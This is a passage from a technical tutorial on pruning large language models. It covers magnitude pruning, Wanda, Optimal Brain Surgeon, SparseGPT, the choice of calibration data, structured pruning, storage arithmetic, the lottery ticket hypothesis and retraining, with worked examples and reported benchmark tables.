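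They still expect decay to reduce superposition in language models, and propose that training methods that encourage superposition could improve small models. Han's results suggest using more decay, at least for models that will be fine-tuned. The two recommendations may not conflict, because nobody in either study measured both superposition and plasticity in the same models.

A direct test would be to train two language models that differ only in weight decay and compare the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for each token. Liu and colleagues scaled each row of this matrix to length 1 and averaged the squared overlaps between rows. If the rows' directions are spread evenly across 4,096 dimensions, the average should be about 1/4,096, or 0.00024. The original row lengths also matter, because lengths near zero would suggest that the model has stopped representing some tokens.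 The comparison is meaningful only if both runs applied decay to this matrix, which some training recipes exempt.

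## Choosing which weights to remove

A pruning method gives every weight a score that estimates the harm from removing it, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero. The simplest score is the weight's size. Other scores also account for the size of the weight's input, or estimate how the error changes when several weights change together. At 30% sparsity, meaning 30% of the weights are set to zero, the choice of score makes little difference, but at 50% a poor score can make a model unusable when a better score would not. The methods here remove individual weights rather than whole neurons or layers, and they don't retrain the model afterwards.

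### Magnitude

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its absolute value, $|W_{ij}|$, where $W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$. Pruning papers usually give each output its own row, so this matrix is the transpose of the earlier $W$. The method sorts the weights by absolute value, either within each layer or across the whole network, and sets a share of them to zero, starting with the smallest. It needs no data and takes almost no time.

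Weight decay is one reason to expect small weights to be safe to remove, since it shrinks any weight that the gradients don't keep restoring. Suppose two weights both fit the training data best at a value of 1, but the loss has a curvature of 10 for the first and 0.01 for the second. Under plain gradient descent with a decay of 0.1, a weight with curvature $h$ settles at $h/(h+0.1)$, so the first settles at 0.99 and the second at 0.09. Setting the first weight to zero then raises the loss by 5.0, compared with 0.0009 for the second.

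The link is weaker under AdamW, which rescales each gradient, so a weight's size depends more on how consistently its gradients have the same sign than on how large they are. Since the loss is an average over the training data, a small weight may still be essential for a rare input.

### When size misleads

Two networks can compute the same function with very different weights. Suppose a network has one input and two neurons that replace negative values with zero. Neuron A has an incoming weight of 0.5 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, so it contributes 0.2 times any positive input. Neuron B's incoming and outgoing weights are both 0.3, so it contributes 0.09 times the input. Magnitude pruning removes one of B's weights first, which is the right choice because B contributes less.

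Multiplying A's incoming weight by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 changes them to 5 and 0.04, and the neuron still contributes 0.2 times the input. But 0.04 is now the smallest weight in the network, and removing it does more than twice as much damage as removing B. Weight decay discourages such lopsided pairs.

Another problem in large language models is that their inputs differ enormously in size. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding by Dettmers and colleagues that models above about 6 billion weights develop a few features roughly 100 times larger than the rest. Setting these features to zero badly damages the model. Magnitude pruning ignores input size, so it can remove weights that carry these features. In *SparseGPT*, Frantar and Alistarh (2023) applied magnitude pruning to OPT-175B, a model with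 175 billion weights. Accuracy held only up to 10% sparsity and collapsed beyond 30%.

### Wanda: weight times input

Sun and colleagues' method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\lVert X_j\rVert_2$$

Here $X_j$ lists the values of input $j$ for every token in a small sample of text called the calibration data, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares.

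Suppose an output has a weight of 0.5 on an input of typical size 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 on an input of typical size 2.0.

| Weight | Input size | Magnitude score | Wanda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 |

Magnitude pruning removes the 0.2 weight, which typically changes the output by 0.4. Wanda removes the 0.5 weight and changes it by 0.05.

The full procedure works through the network from the first layer to the last:

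1. Run the calibration texts as far as the current layer and measure the size of each input.
2. Multiply each weight's absolute value by the size of its input.
3. For each output separately, sort the incoming weights by score and set the lowest share to zero.
4. Run the texts through the pruned layer, and use the results as the inputs to the next one.

Wanda does not change the weights it keeps. Sun and colleagues pruned every layer except the first, which turns tokens into vectors, and the last, which scores possible next tokens. The pruned layers hold about 99% of the weights.

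Because of step 3, every output loses the same share of its weights. In language models, ranking each output's weights separately worked consistently better than ranking all the weights in a layer together, even with plain magnitude scores. Sun and colleagues saw no such advantage in image classifiers, so the choice needs testing on other kinds of network.

Wanda also avoids the problem with neuron A. When A's outgoing weight shrinks tenfold and A's activation grows tenfold, their product stays the same. Wanda compares A's incoming weights only with one another, so multiplying them all by 10 doesn't change which ones it removes.

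Wanda's weakness is that it scores each weight independently. If two inputs nearly always carry the same information, the network could do without one of them, but Wanda may give high scores to the weights on both.

### Optimal Brain Damage

Methods that account for such overlaps start from an estimate of how the loss changes when the weights change. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Easy Task-aware Pruning for Large Language Models*, set out the derivation. If $\delta$ is the list of changes to the weights, the change in the loss is approximately

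$$\Delta L \approx g^\top\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

where $g$ is the gradient and $H$, the Hessian, is a table of curvatures. The diagonal entry $H_{jj}$ is the curvature for weight $j$ alone, and the other entries record how changing one weight alters the gradient for another. At the end of training the gradient should be close to zero, which leaves only the second term.

Optimal Brain Damage, which LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1989, also drops the off-diagonal entries. Removing weight $j$ changes it by $-w_j$, so the estimated damage is

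$$\tfrac{1}{2}H_{jj}\,w_j^2$$

The procedure is to compute the curvature for each weight, multiply, and remove the weights with the lowest results.

Weight decay makes Optimal Brain Damage's estimate slightly too low, because the gradient is not quite zero where training stops. In the earlier example, where decay held a weight at 0.909 instead of 1, the estimated increase in loss from removing the weight is 0.413, but the true increase is 0.496.

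Wanda is a local version of this method. If the aim is to preserve the output of one layer rather than the loss of the whole network, the curvature for a weight on input $j$ is $\lVert X_j\rVert_2^2$. The estimated damage is then half the square of Wanda's score, so both rank the weights in the same order. The local version takes far less compute because it needs no gradients, but it doesn't account for whether later layers use the output it preserves.

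### Optimal Brain Surgeon and error compensation

Hassibi and colleagues' Optimal Brain Surgeon (1993) keeps the off-diagonal entries. It also adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the loss of the one it removes, which is error compensation. For weight $m$, the cost of removal after the best adjustment, and the adjustment itself, are

$$\text{cost}_m = \frac{w_m^2}{2\,[H^{-1}]_{mm}}, \qquad \delta = -\frac{w_m}{[H^{-1}]_{mm}}\,H^{-1}_{:,m}$$

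where $H^{-1}_{:,m}$ is column $m$ of the inverse of $H$. The method scores every weight, removes the cheapest, adjusts the others and starts again. Frantar and Alistarh omit the factor of ½ from the cost, which doesn't change the ranking.

Take an output with weights of 1.0 and 0.6 on two inputs. Each input has an average square of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9, so

$$H = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.9\\ 0.9 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix}5.26 & -4.74\\ -4.74 & 5.26\end{pmatrix}$$

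1. Removing the 0.6 weight without any adjustment costs ½ × 0.6² = 0.18.
2. The adjustment adds 0.6 × 4.74 / 5.26 = 0.54 to the other weight, which rises from 1.0 to 1.54.
3. The cost after this adjustment is 0.6² / (2 × 5.26), or 0.034.

The remaining input can replace 0.9 of the missing one, and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The 0.034 comes from the part of the missing input that can't be predicted from the remaining one.

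Compensation can also change which weight to remove. Suppose the same output has a third weight of 0.3, on an input of the same size that is unrelated to the other two. Removing this weight increases the error by ½ × 0.3² = 0.045. Magnitude pruning and Wanda would both remove it, since it has the lowest score. Optimal Brain Surgeon would remove the 0.6 weight, because adjusting the weight on another input can replace most of its contribution to the output.

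The adjustment depends on the first two inputs staying correlated. If the layer later processes text in which they are unrelated, replacing the original pair of weights with 1.54 gives an error of 0.326, nearly twice the 0.18 without the adjustment. In this example, the adjustment helps only while the correlation stays above 0.45.

### SparseGPT

Optimal Brain Surgeon is too slow for a large language model, even when applied to one layer at a time. Each row of a layer's weight matrix loses different weights, so each row needs its own inverse of $H$. In a transformer, the total computation grows with the fourth power of the width of the residual stream.

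Frantar and Alistarh's method, SparseGPT, uses the same sequence of inverses for every row. To make this possible, it works through the columns from left to right, and when it removes a weight, it adjusts only the weights further to the right in the same row. If a row has four weights and the second is removed, the third and fourth change but the first does not. This makes the compensation weaker, because the weights to the left can no longer be adjusted.

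For each layer, the steps are:

1. Run the calibration texts and compute $H = XX^\top$, where each row of $X$ holds the values of one input, and add a small constant to the diagonal so that the inverse exists.
2. Take the next 128 columns, score each weight by its square divided by $[H^{-1}]_{jj}$, and mark the lowest-scoring share for removal.
3. Go through these columns from left to right, setting each marked weight to zero and adjusting the weights to its right.
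4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the next 128 columns, using the adjusted weights.

At each column, the inverse covers only that column and the columns to its right. Choosing the weights in blocks lets the method keep more weights in some columns than in others, which matters because a few inputs are much larger than the rest.

SparseGPT pruned OPT-175B in under 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor. Sun and colleagues reported that Wanda's scores can be computed up to 300 times faster than SparseGPT's, but both methods also run the calibration texts through the model, so the difference in total time is much smaller. *Efficient Plug-and-Play Weight Refinement for Sparse Large Language Models* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that pruning Llama 2 7B (7 billion weights) took 4.4 minutes with Wanda and 12.4 minutes with SparseGPT.

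### Results in 2023

Frantar and Alistarh found that SparseGPT could remove 50% to 60% of the weights in the largest open models of the time with little rise in perplexity. Sun and colleagues then compared SparseGPT with Wanda, with half the weights removed, by average accuracy on seven sets of questions.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 60.0% | 46.9% | 54.9% | 54.2% |
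| LLaMA 65B | 67.0% | 62.7% | 66.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 67.1% | 60.9% | 67.3% | 67.0% |

Wanda did about as well as SparseGPT without adjusting the remaining weights. The largest models lost almost nothing on these questions, while the smallest lost more than five points with either method. Researchers still use both methods as standard baselines, but these scores come from older models, and magnitude pruning in particular does far worse on some newer ones.

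### What newer methods add

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-Training Pruning of Large Language Models with Statistical Correction*, change Wanda's score in two ways. Large inputs raise a weight's score less than they do in Wanda, so an input that varies 100 times as much as another raises the score by a factor of 10 instead of 100. The new score is also lower for all the weights on an input if those weights differ widely in value. After pruning, they rescale the surviving weights in each column, and then in each row, so that their overall spread roughly matches the original. This correction uses only the weights, not their inputs.

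The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at 50% sparsity, where lower is better.

| Model | Unpruned | Magnitude | Wanda | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.12 | 14.90 | 6.41 | 6.19 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.57 | 6.37 | 5.46 | 5.32 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.14 | 310.68 | 9.86 | 8.17 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2.86 | 10.58 | 5.80 | 5.18 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.85 | 395.41 | 10.60 | 7.67 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 3.88 | 734.04 | 5.22 | 4.79 |

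The gain over Wanda is small on Llama 2 and much larger on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Magnitude pruning destroys three of the six models, including the largest, so its tolerable result on Llama 2 13B doesn't predict how well it works on newer models.

A second test on Llama 2 13B covers several levels of sparsity and includes SparseGPT.

| Sparsity | Magnitude | Wanda | SparseGPT | Yu and colleagues |
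|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.59 | 4.60 | 4.59 | 4.57 |
| 30% | 4.82 | 4.79 | 4.78 | 4.72 |
| 50% | 6.37 | 5.59 | 5.63 | 5.32 |
| 60% | 11.22 | 7.02 | 7.74 | 6.33 |
| 70% | 275.23 | 45.77 | 18.04 | 10.52 |

Up to 30% sparsity, all four methods give nearly the same result, so the one that needs the least computation is good enough. At 50%, Wanda scores 5.59 here but 5.46 in the other test, and Yu and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy is about as large as the smaller estimate of their gain, so the improvement on this model at 50% is uncertain. The improvement at 70% is far too large to come from such a discrepancy, although perplexity has more than doubled by then.

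The rescaling step can also make the model worse. Applying it after Wanda to Llama 3 70B raised perplexity from 5.80 to 6.83. The step takes little time, so it makes sense to measure perplexity with and without it.

Xie and colleagues use Wanda or SparseGPT to choose which weights to remove, and improve only how the remaining weights are adjusted to compensate. The best values for the remaining weights solve an ordinary least-squares problem, but solving it exactly requires inverting a separate matrix for each row. They instead approach the solution in up to 20 rounds, with a growing penalty that pushes the unwanted weights towards zero.

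They tested this on one layer of Llama 2 13B after Wanda had removed half its weights. The error in the layer's output, as a share of the output's size, was 0.200 before refinement. The exact solution lowered it to 0.145 in 267 seconds, and their method to 0.156 in 0.3 seconds. At 70% sparsity they report a smaller error for their method than for the exact solution, which shouldn't be possible, so the comparison is only approximate.

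Perplexity fell too, in some cases by a lot:

| Model | Sparsity | Wanda | Wanda, refined | SparseGPT | SparseGPT, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 10.05 | 9.79 | 9.61 | 9.01 |
| Llama 2 7B | 70% | 73.83 | 22.98 | 23.66 | 20.23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60% | 22.84 | 14.71 | 13.83 | 12.92 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70% | 106.33 | 34.02 | 39.14 | 32.86 |

The largest gains are over Wanda, which doesn't compensate for the weights it removes. Over SparseGPT, refinement cuts perplexity by 6% to 7% at 60% sparsity and by 14% to 16% at 70%. It added less than two minutes to SparseGPT's run time on Llama 2 7B, so it seems worth trying. But a perplexity of 33 is more than five times what Yu and colleagues measured for the unpruned Llama 3 8B, so 70% sparsity is still not safe, even with better compensation.

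### How calibration data decides what survives

Wanda, SparseGPT and both newer methods take their measurements from calibration data, usually 128 passages from C4, a collection of web pages. Each passage is 2,048 tokens long, so the choice of which weights to remove, out of billions, depends on about 262,000 tokens.

The earlier pair of weights, 0.5 and 0.2, shows the risk. Suppose their input sizes are 0.1 and 2.0 on web text, but 3.0 and 0.1 on computer code. With web text as calibration data, Wanda removes the 0.5 weight, which changes the output by only 0.05 on web text but by 1.5 on code. With equal amounts of both, the root-mean-square input sizes are about 2.12 and 1.42, so the scores are 1.06 and 0.28 and Wanda removes the 0.2 weight. The change in output then rises from 0.05 to 0.4 on web text but falls from 1.5 to 0.02 on code.

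SparseGPT depends more on the calibration data, because it uses the data both to choose which weights to remove and to calculate the adjustments. If two inputs are correlated in the calibration texts but not in the texts the model later processes, the adjustment can add to the damage from pruning.

### Calibrating in different languages

Kurz, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Language-targeted Pruning*, tested whether a model meant for one language should be pruned using calibration data in that language. They pruned versions of Llama 3 and Aya 23, a model family built for many languages, to 50% sparsity. Each calibration set contained 512 passages of 1,024 tokens from web text in Arabic, Chinese, English, German, Russian, Spanish or Swahili.

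Perplexity was lower when the calibration data was in the same language as the test text. After pruning with SparseGPT, Llama 3 8B had a perplexity of 19.1 on Arabic text with Arabic calibration data and 39.8 with English data. The error in the layers' outputs was also smallest for the calibration language.

Results on multiple-choice questions were much less predictable. Calibrating in the language of the test gave the best score in 58% of comparisons for Llama 3 and 46% for Aya 23, well above the roughly 14% expected by chance, but many of the differences were within the margin of error. On an English reading test, Llama 3 8B scored 60.5% after English calibration with SparseGPT and between 64% and 69% after calibration in German, Spanish, Russian or Swahili. On MMLU, an exam in many academic subjects, Russian calibration gave the highest score in all six test languages, including English.

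Calibration also did little to protect stored facts. After SparseGPT pruning, Llama 3 8B scored between 20.3 and 22.4 out of 100 on English questions answered from memory, whichever language Kurz and colleagues calibrated in. They suggest that calibrating in a given language preserves features specific to that language, such as its grammar and vocabulary, but not the more general features behind knowledge and reasoning. Low perplexity in the target language is weak evidence that a pruned model's other abilities are intact.

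On the reading test, calibrating on a mixture of all seven languages, still with 512 passages in total, beat calibrating in any one language for five of the six test languages. Most of these margins were only about a point, so the mixture's main advantage is that it avoids the worst results. For instance, calibrating in Chinese gave 35.2% on the Spanish version, compared with 59.7% for the mixture.

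### Mixing calibration sources

The case for mixing calibration texts is stronger when they represent different abilities. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured "retention", the pruned model's score as a percentage of the original model's. They averaged it over general ability, common sense, mathematics and code.

When SparseGPT pruned Llama 3.1 8B to 60% sparsity using calibration data from C4, the model retained 60.7% of its general ability, 14.5% of its mathematical ability and 0.4% of its coding ability. Calibrating on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, raised retention to 52.2% for mathematics and 19.9% for coding, but lowered it to 46.2% for general ability. None of the 15 calibration sources tested preserved all three abilities.

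They then kept the total at 128 passages but drew a quarter from each of four kinds of source. Average retention rose to 58.8%, compared with 40.0% for C4 and 50.0% for MetaMath. The advantage over C4 grew from 4.6 points at 30% sparsity to 18.8 points at 60%. The exact proportions mattered little, but mixtures weighted towards mathematics or code did worse than equal shares.

The sources matched the abilities in the tests, so the mixture might have suited only those tests. Xu and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on benchmarks they had not used to choose the data, and the mixture still led C4 by 64.4% to 44.4%. The result also held for Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 70B. However, they tested only English, and even with the best mixture, Llama 3.1 8B kept little more than half of its original scores on the main tests.

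With Wanda, average retention on Llama 3.1 8B ranged only from 34.0% to 38.5% across calibration datasets. Wanda is less sensitive to the choice of data than SparseGPT, as its simpler use of the data would suggest, but its best result here was still below SparseGPT's worst. The two methods nearly tied in 2023, and the higher sparsity and harder tests are likely reasons for the difference.

Developers who have no suitable texts can have the model write them. Xu and colleagues prompted the unpruned model for text covering each of the four abilities, kept passages whose perplexity fell within a chosen range, and rejected those that repeated the same phrases. Average retention was 57.1%, close to the result with real texts. When they generated text without covering each ability separately, retention was 12.3 points lower.

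Better calibration data can delay a model's collapse as sparsity rises, but not prevent it. *OBC-Prune* (2026) compares four ways of choosing this data for models trained to reason step by step, again with SparseGPT. Accuracy was similar for all four up to 30% sparsity, differed most at 50% to 60%, and approached zero for all four above 70%. *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that the choice of calibration data matters most at high sparsity.

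For a model that must keep several abilities, the best-supported calibration data is an equal mixture of texts that exercise each ability, with none taken from the tests used to judge the result. Pruning several copies of the model with different random samples of those texts shows how much of any difference in results is due to chance. It also helps to measure the error in each layer's output separately for web text, code, mathematics and each language the model must handle. A large error on one kind of text is a reason to add more of that text to the calibration data. However, the language experiments showed that a model can still give wrong answers when the error is small.

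## Choosing how much to remove, in what shape, and how to retrain

How much of a network an engineer can safely remove depends on the shape of the cuts and on how much retraining follows. Removing half the weights, each chosen individually, does the least damage, but the model runs no faster on ordinary hardware. An engineer can nearly double the speed by removing half the layers instead, but the model is then almost useless until further training repairs it.

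### Five shapes

Unstructured pruning scatters zeros through the matrices without shrinking them. Processors handle large blocks of numbers in a fixed pattern, so zeros in unpredictable places don't speed up the computation.

The 2:4 pattern keeps exactly two weights in every group of four. Because every group has the same number of zeros, a chip with suitable circuits can skip half the multiplications. However, the pattern restricts which weights can be removed. Suppose one group contains the weights 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and another contains 0.05, 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02. Unstructured magnitude pruning that removes half the weights would remove the whole second group. Under 2:4, it has to remove 0.7 and keep 0.05, and the sum of the squared weights it removes rises from 0.005 to 0.50.

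Removing neurons or attention heads leaves smaller dense matrices, which any processor can handle. An engineer can also narrow the residual stream, which shrinks every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. Removing a whole layer is simpler still, because the residual stream then passes straight from the layer before it to the layer after it.

In a mixture-of-experts model, each expert is a separate feed-forward block, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 per token. Removing 32 experts halves the layer's memory, but each token still passes through 4 experts, so the arithmetic per token stays the same. Any gain in speed comes from moving less data or from fitting the model on fewer chips.

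Removing experts probably removes stored knowledge, because Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity depends mainly on a model's total weights, including those that most tokens never use. Consistent with this, *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) found that, for a given amount of training computation, models that left a larger share of their weights idle on each token reached a lower loss. An expert that rarely runs may hold knowledge of a rare language or subject, so the calibration data should include the rare material that the model must keep.

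### Measured costs and gains

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, compared the other four shapes on one model. They trained a network with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture on 200 billion tokens, pruned copies of it by a nominal 50%, leaving about 4.5 billion non-zero weights in each, and retrained each copy on another 50 billion tokens. Accuracy is the average over eight question sets. The unpruned model scored 68.6%, and guessing would score about 34%.

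| What they removed | Method | Right after pruning | After retraining | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered weights | Wanda | 64.3% | 68.1% | 1.0× |
| Scattered weights | SparseGPT | 65.4% | 67.5% | 1.0× |
| Two in every four | Wanda | 56.0% | 66.7% | 1.0× |
| Two in every four | SparseGPT | 60.9% | 66.7% | 1.0× |
| Neurons and heads | FLAP | 48.6% | 66.5% | 1.5× |
| Neurons and stream width | Minitron, width | 33.5% | 66.3% | 1.4× |
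| Neurons and stream width | Sheared LLaMA | 63.3% | 65.9% | 1.4× |
| Whole layers | Minitron, depth | 41.5% | 64.4% | 1.9× |

Before retraining, the shapes differ by more than 30 points. Afterwards they differ by less than 4. The width-pruned Minitron copy started at the level of guessing, with a perplexity above 36,000 on Wikipedia text, and still finished within 2 points of the best. For a model that will go through long retraining, the score right after pruning is therefore a poor basis for choosing a method. (Sheared LLaMA trains the weights while it chooses what to remove, which helps explain its high starting score.)

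The retrained copies also had 25% more training data than the unpruned model. The unpruned model would probably have improved with the same extra data, so pruning reduces performance by somewhat more than the gap to 68.6%.

The speeds are for training on Google's TPU v4 chips, which have no circuits for sparse matrices. Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips have them, and Xu and colleagues note that 2:4 models run meaningfully faster on those chips, while models with scattered zeros do not. Narrower matrices also speed up training by less than they reduce arithmetic. The width-pruned Minitron model needed 1.7 times less arithmetic than the original but trained only 1.4 times faster.

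### The memory sum

A model with 7 billion weights, at 16 bits (2 bytes) each, takes up 14 GB. Setting half of the weights to zero doesn't shrink the file if it keeps the usual dense format, because each zero still takes up 16 bits. It doesn't save time either, because the processor still multiplies by every zero.

To save memory, the file has to leave the zeros out and record where they were. The simplest record is a map with one bit per original weight, 1 for kept and 0 for removed:

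1. The 3.5 billion remaining weights take 3.5 billion × 2 bytes, or 7 GB.
2. The map takes 7 billion bits, or 0.875 GB.
3. The total is 7.875 GB, about 7.9 GB, which is 44% less than the dense file.

In general, with $b$ bits per weight and sparsity $s$, the file needs

$$b(1-s) + 1$$

bits per original weight, so it is smaller than the dense file only when $s$ is greater than $1/b$. That threshold is about 6% for 16-bit weights and 25% for 4-bit weights. At 4 bits, the dense model takes 3.5 GB and the half-empty one about 2.6 GB, so pruning saves much less on a model that someone has already compressed by rounding.

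Storing a 32-bit position with each remaining weight, instead of a map, takes 3.5 billion × 6 bytes, or 21 GB, which is more than the dense model. The 2:4 pattern keeps two weights in every group of four and needs two bits to locate each, so the model takes 7.9 GB, the same as with the map. Removing half the weights as whole neurons, heads, layers or experts needs no map and leaves 7 GB.

A smaller file doesn't guarantee that the model will use less memory when it runs. If the software expands the weights back into dense matrices when it loads them, the model again occupies 14 GB. A claimed saving is best judged by the memory in use while the model runs and the time per token on the chip that will run it.

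### How far to go

Xu and colleagues also pruned more heavily, by layers and by width, again with 50 billion tokens of retraining.

| Nominal share removed | Layers: accuracy | Layers: speed | Width: accuracy | Width: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64.4% | 1.9× | 66.3% | 1.4× |
| 62.5% | 56.4% | 4.2× | 64.9% | 2.0× |
| 75% | 51.7% | 7.2× | 61.0% | 2.4× |
| 81.3% | 48.1% | 11.2× | 59.3% | 2.9× |

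When both methods remove the same share of weights, width pruning gives a more accurate model and layer pruning gives a faster one. For someone who needs a particular speed, it is more useful to compare models that run equally fast. At about twice the original speed, the width-pruned model scores 64.9% with 3.1 billion weights, and the layer-pruned model scores 64.4% with 4.5 billion. Width pruning is the better choice at that speed because it gives about the same accuracy in less memory. Only layer pruning exceeded three times the original speed, and it lost at least 12 points of accuracy in doing so.

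These percentages apply when the model is retrained on tens of billions of tokens. With little or no retraining, structured pruning harms the model at much lower percentages, and removing scattered weights is safer.

### The lottery ticket hypothesis

Retraining normally starts from the weights that remain after pruning. The lottery ticket experiments tested whether the smaller network could have learned the task by itself from the beginning. Until then, researchers had generally found such sparse networks hard to train from scratch.

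The procedure, also called iterative magnitude pruning, is:

1. Set the weights of a large network at random and save a copy.
2. Train the network to the end.
3. Remove a share of the remaining weights, starting with the smallest.
4. Reset the other weights to their saved values, and keep the removed ones at zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the network is sparse enough, then train it one last time.

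A final network that does as well as the full one is called a "winning ticket". *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) reported tickets that reached accuracy comparable to the original network's in a comparable number of training steps, and some that learned faster and scored higher. The hypothesis is that large, randomly initialised networks generally contain such subnetworks. The saved starting values matter as well as the positions of the remaining weights, since the same sparse network does worse when it starts from new random weights.

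*Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) soon corrected the claim. Resetting to the initial weights produced no winning tickets in two deeper image classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-19. Rewinding to a slightly later checkpoint, step 500 for ResNet-18 and step 100 for VGG-19, did produce them, and the sparse networks then outperformed the full ones. Rewinding to much later checkpoints often lowered accuracy again. The amended procedure therefore saves its copy of the weights a little way into training, and *Considering Layerwise Importance in the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2023) calls it lottery ticket rewinding.

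One explanation, which *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets* (2021) repeats, is stability. At the very start of training, the random order of the data can send a sparse network towards quite different solutions. A little later, that randomness has much less effect, so the sparse network can follow roughly the same course as the full one. Frankle's later thesis, *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, which has the same main title as the original paper, accordingly says that typical image networks contain such subnetworks "from an early point in training".

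Researchers disagree about whether anyone has proved the lottery ticket hypothesis. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, write that many works have proved it both empirically and theoretically. *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws* (2025) says that the original version remains unproven. The second statement is more exact, because the best-known proofs are of a different claim, that a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that approximates the desired function without any training. The original hypothesis says that a subnetwork will train as well as the whole network.

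The hypothesis gives a reason to think that much of a large language model can be removed, but no practical way to find the part to keep. If each round removes 20% of the remaining weights, ten rounds leave 10.7% of them and require ten full training runs before the final network is trained. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025) say in *The Journey Matters* that this takes too much compute at the scale of current models. *Playing the lottery with rewards and multiple languages* (2019) extended the experiments to language tasks and reinforcement learning, but with networks far smaller than today's.

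The lottery ticket hypothesis also doesn't imply that a finished language model can lose 90% of its weights. A winning ticket goes through a complete training run after pruning, while most pruned language models get only a small fraction of that training.

### Three ways to retrain

One-shot pruning removes all the selected weights at once and then trains the rest. If the removed weights are scattered, the training program has to reset them to zero after every step, because the gradient would otherwise bring them back. Too high a learning rate overwrites the knowledge left in the model. Xu and colleagues tried five peak rates from 0.00001 to 0.001 in short trial runs and kept the one with the lowest training loss. They raised the rate over the first 5% of steps and then lowered it to a tenth of its peak. They also cite evidence that mixing in a small share of the original pretraining data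 reduces forgetting.

Gradual pruning alternates between removing a few weights and training. The network can adjust between removals, and the engineer can score the weights again after each round, which matters because their ranking changes as the network shrinks. Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, scored attention heads and neurons before and after pruning. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.95 after 10% pruning, but only 0.69 to 0.77 after 50% pruning.

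Jin and colleagues pruned gradually during pretraining. They trained the full network first, then removed the smallest weights every 100 steps, then trained the sparse network with the removed weights held at zero. To reach 80% sparsity in 100 rounds, each round removes about 1.6% of the remaining weights. They tested several ways of dividing computation between the three stages, and a split of 25%, 50% and 25% always came within 0.01 of the lowest loss. Spending half the computation before pruning gave worse results, especially at high sparsity, because it left too little for recovery.

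Distillation changes what the network trains on. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next in the text. In distillation, a second model, called the teacher, reads the same text, and the pruned model learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible token. A common loss is

$$\sum_t p_t \ln\frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

where $p_t$ is the teacher's probability for token $t$ and $q_t$ the pruned model's. Suppose the teacher gives three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the pruned model gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the first token is the one in the text, ordinary training pushes down the scores of the other two equally. Distillation lowers only the third, because the second is already right. Each token of text therefore carries more information about how the original model behaved.

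The original model is the natural teacher for distillation because the aim is to restore its behaviour, and its vocabulary is the same, so the two models' probabilities can be compared token by token. An unpruned copy with fixed weights processes the same texts as the pruned model, and only the pruned model is updated. This requires an extra pass through the larger model for every batch, and the pruned model also learns the teacher's mistakes. Xu and colleagues retrained without distillation and acknowledge that it might have improved their structured models, so their figures may understate how well structured pruning can work.

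### Which order, and which data

The usual order is to prune a model and then retrain it to recover lost performance. Salim and colleagues also tried distilling first and pruning afterwards. They removed attention heads and neurons from instruction-tuned Llama models at five levels, from 10% to 50%, and varied the data used in each stage. The teacher was Gemma 3 12B, a different and larger model, so the experiment provides little evidence about distillation from the original model.

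Order mattered little. Pruning first gave the better average in 31 of 45 matched pairs, but only by 0.9 percentage points. The advantage was 2 points when the pruning data was a mixture and indistinguishable from zero when the data came from a single source.

The pruning data mattered far more. Their specialist task was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on which the unpruned model scored 72.3%. With 30% removed and no retraining, the model scored 50.6% when they used mathematics problems to decide what to remove, 42.2% when they used a mixture of mathematics and books, and 4.2% when they used books alone. Recovery training on mathematics did not repair the model pruned with books, whose score fell further, to 2.4%.

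For the recovery stage, they recommend examples of instructions with good answers, because following instructions is the first ability to fail under pruning. The evidence for this recommendation is weaker. At 50% pruning, in the model pruned using mathematics data, instruction data raised the score on IFEval, a test of obeying explicit instructions, from 30.9% to 40.3%, while mathematics data raised it only to 32.1%. In the model pruned using books, instruction data gave no gain. Recovery added about one point on average across all settings.

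The recovery stage also used only 1.5 million tokens from each dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues used 50 billion. Salim and colleagues ran each setting once and tested one specialist task. Their result is good evidence for using data from the model's intended task to choose what to remove, especially when little computation is available for retraining. It is weaker evidence about what long retraining can fix.

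### Scaling laws for sparse training

A scaling law predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The standard form is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

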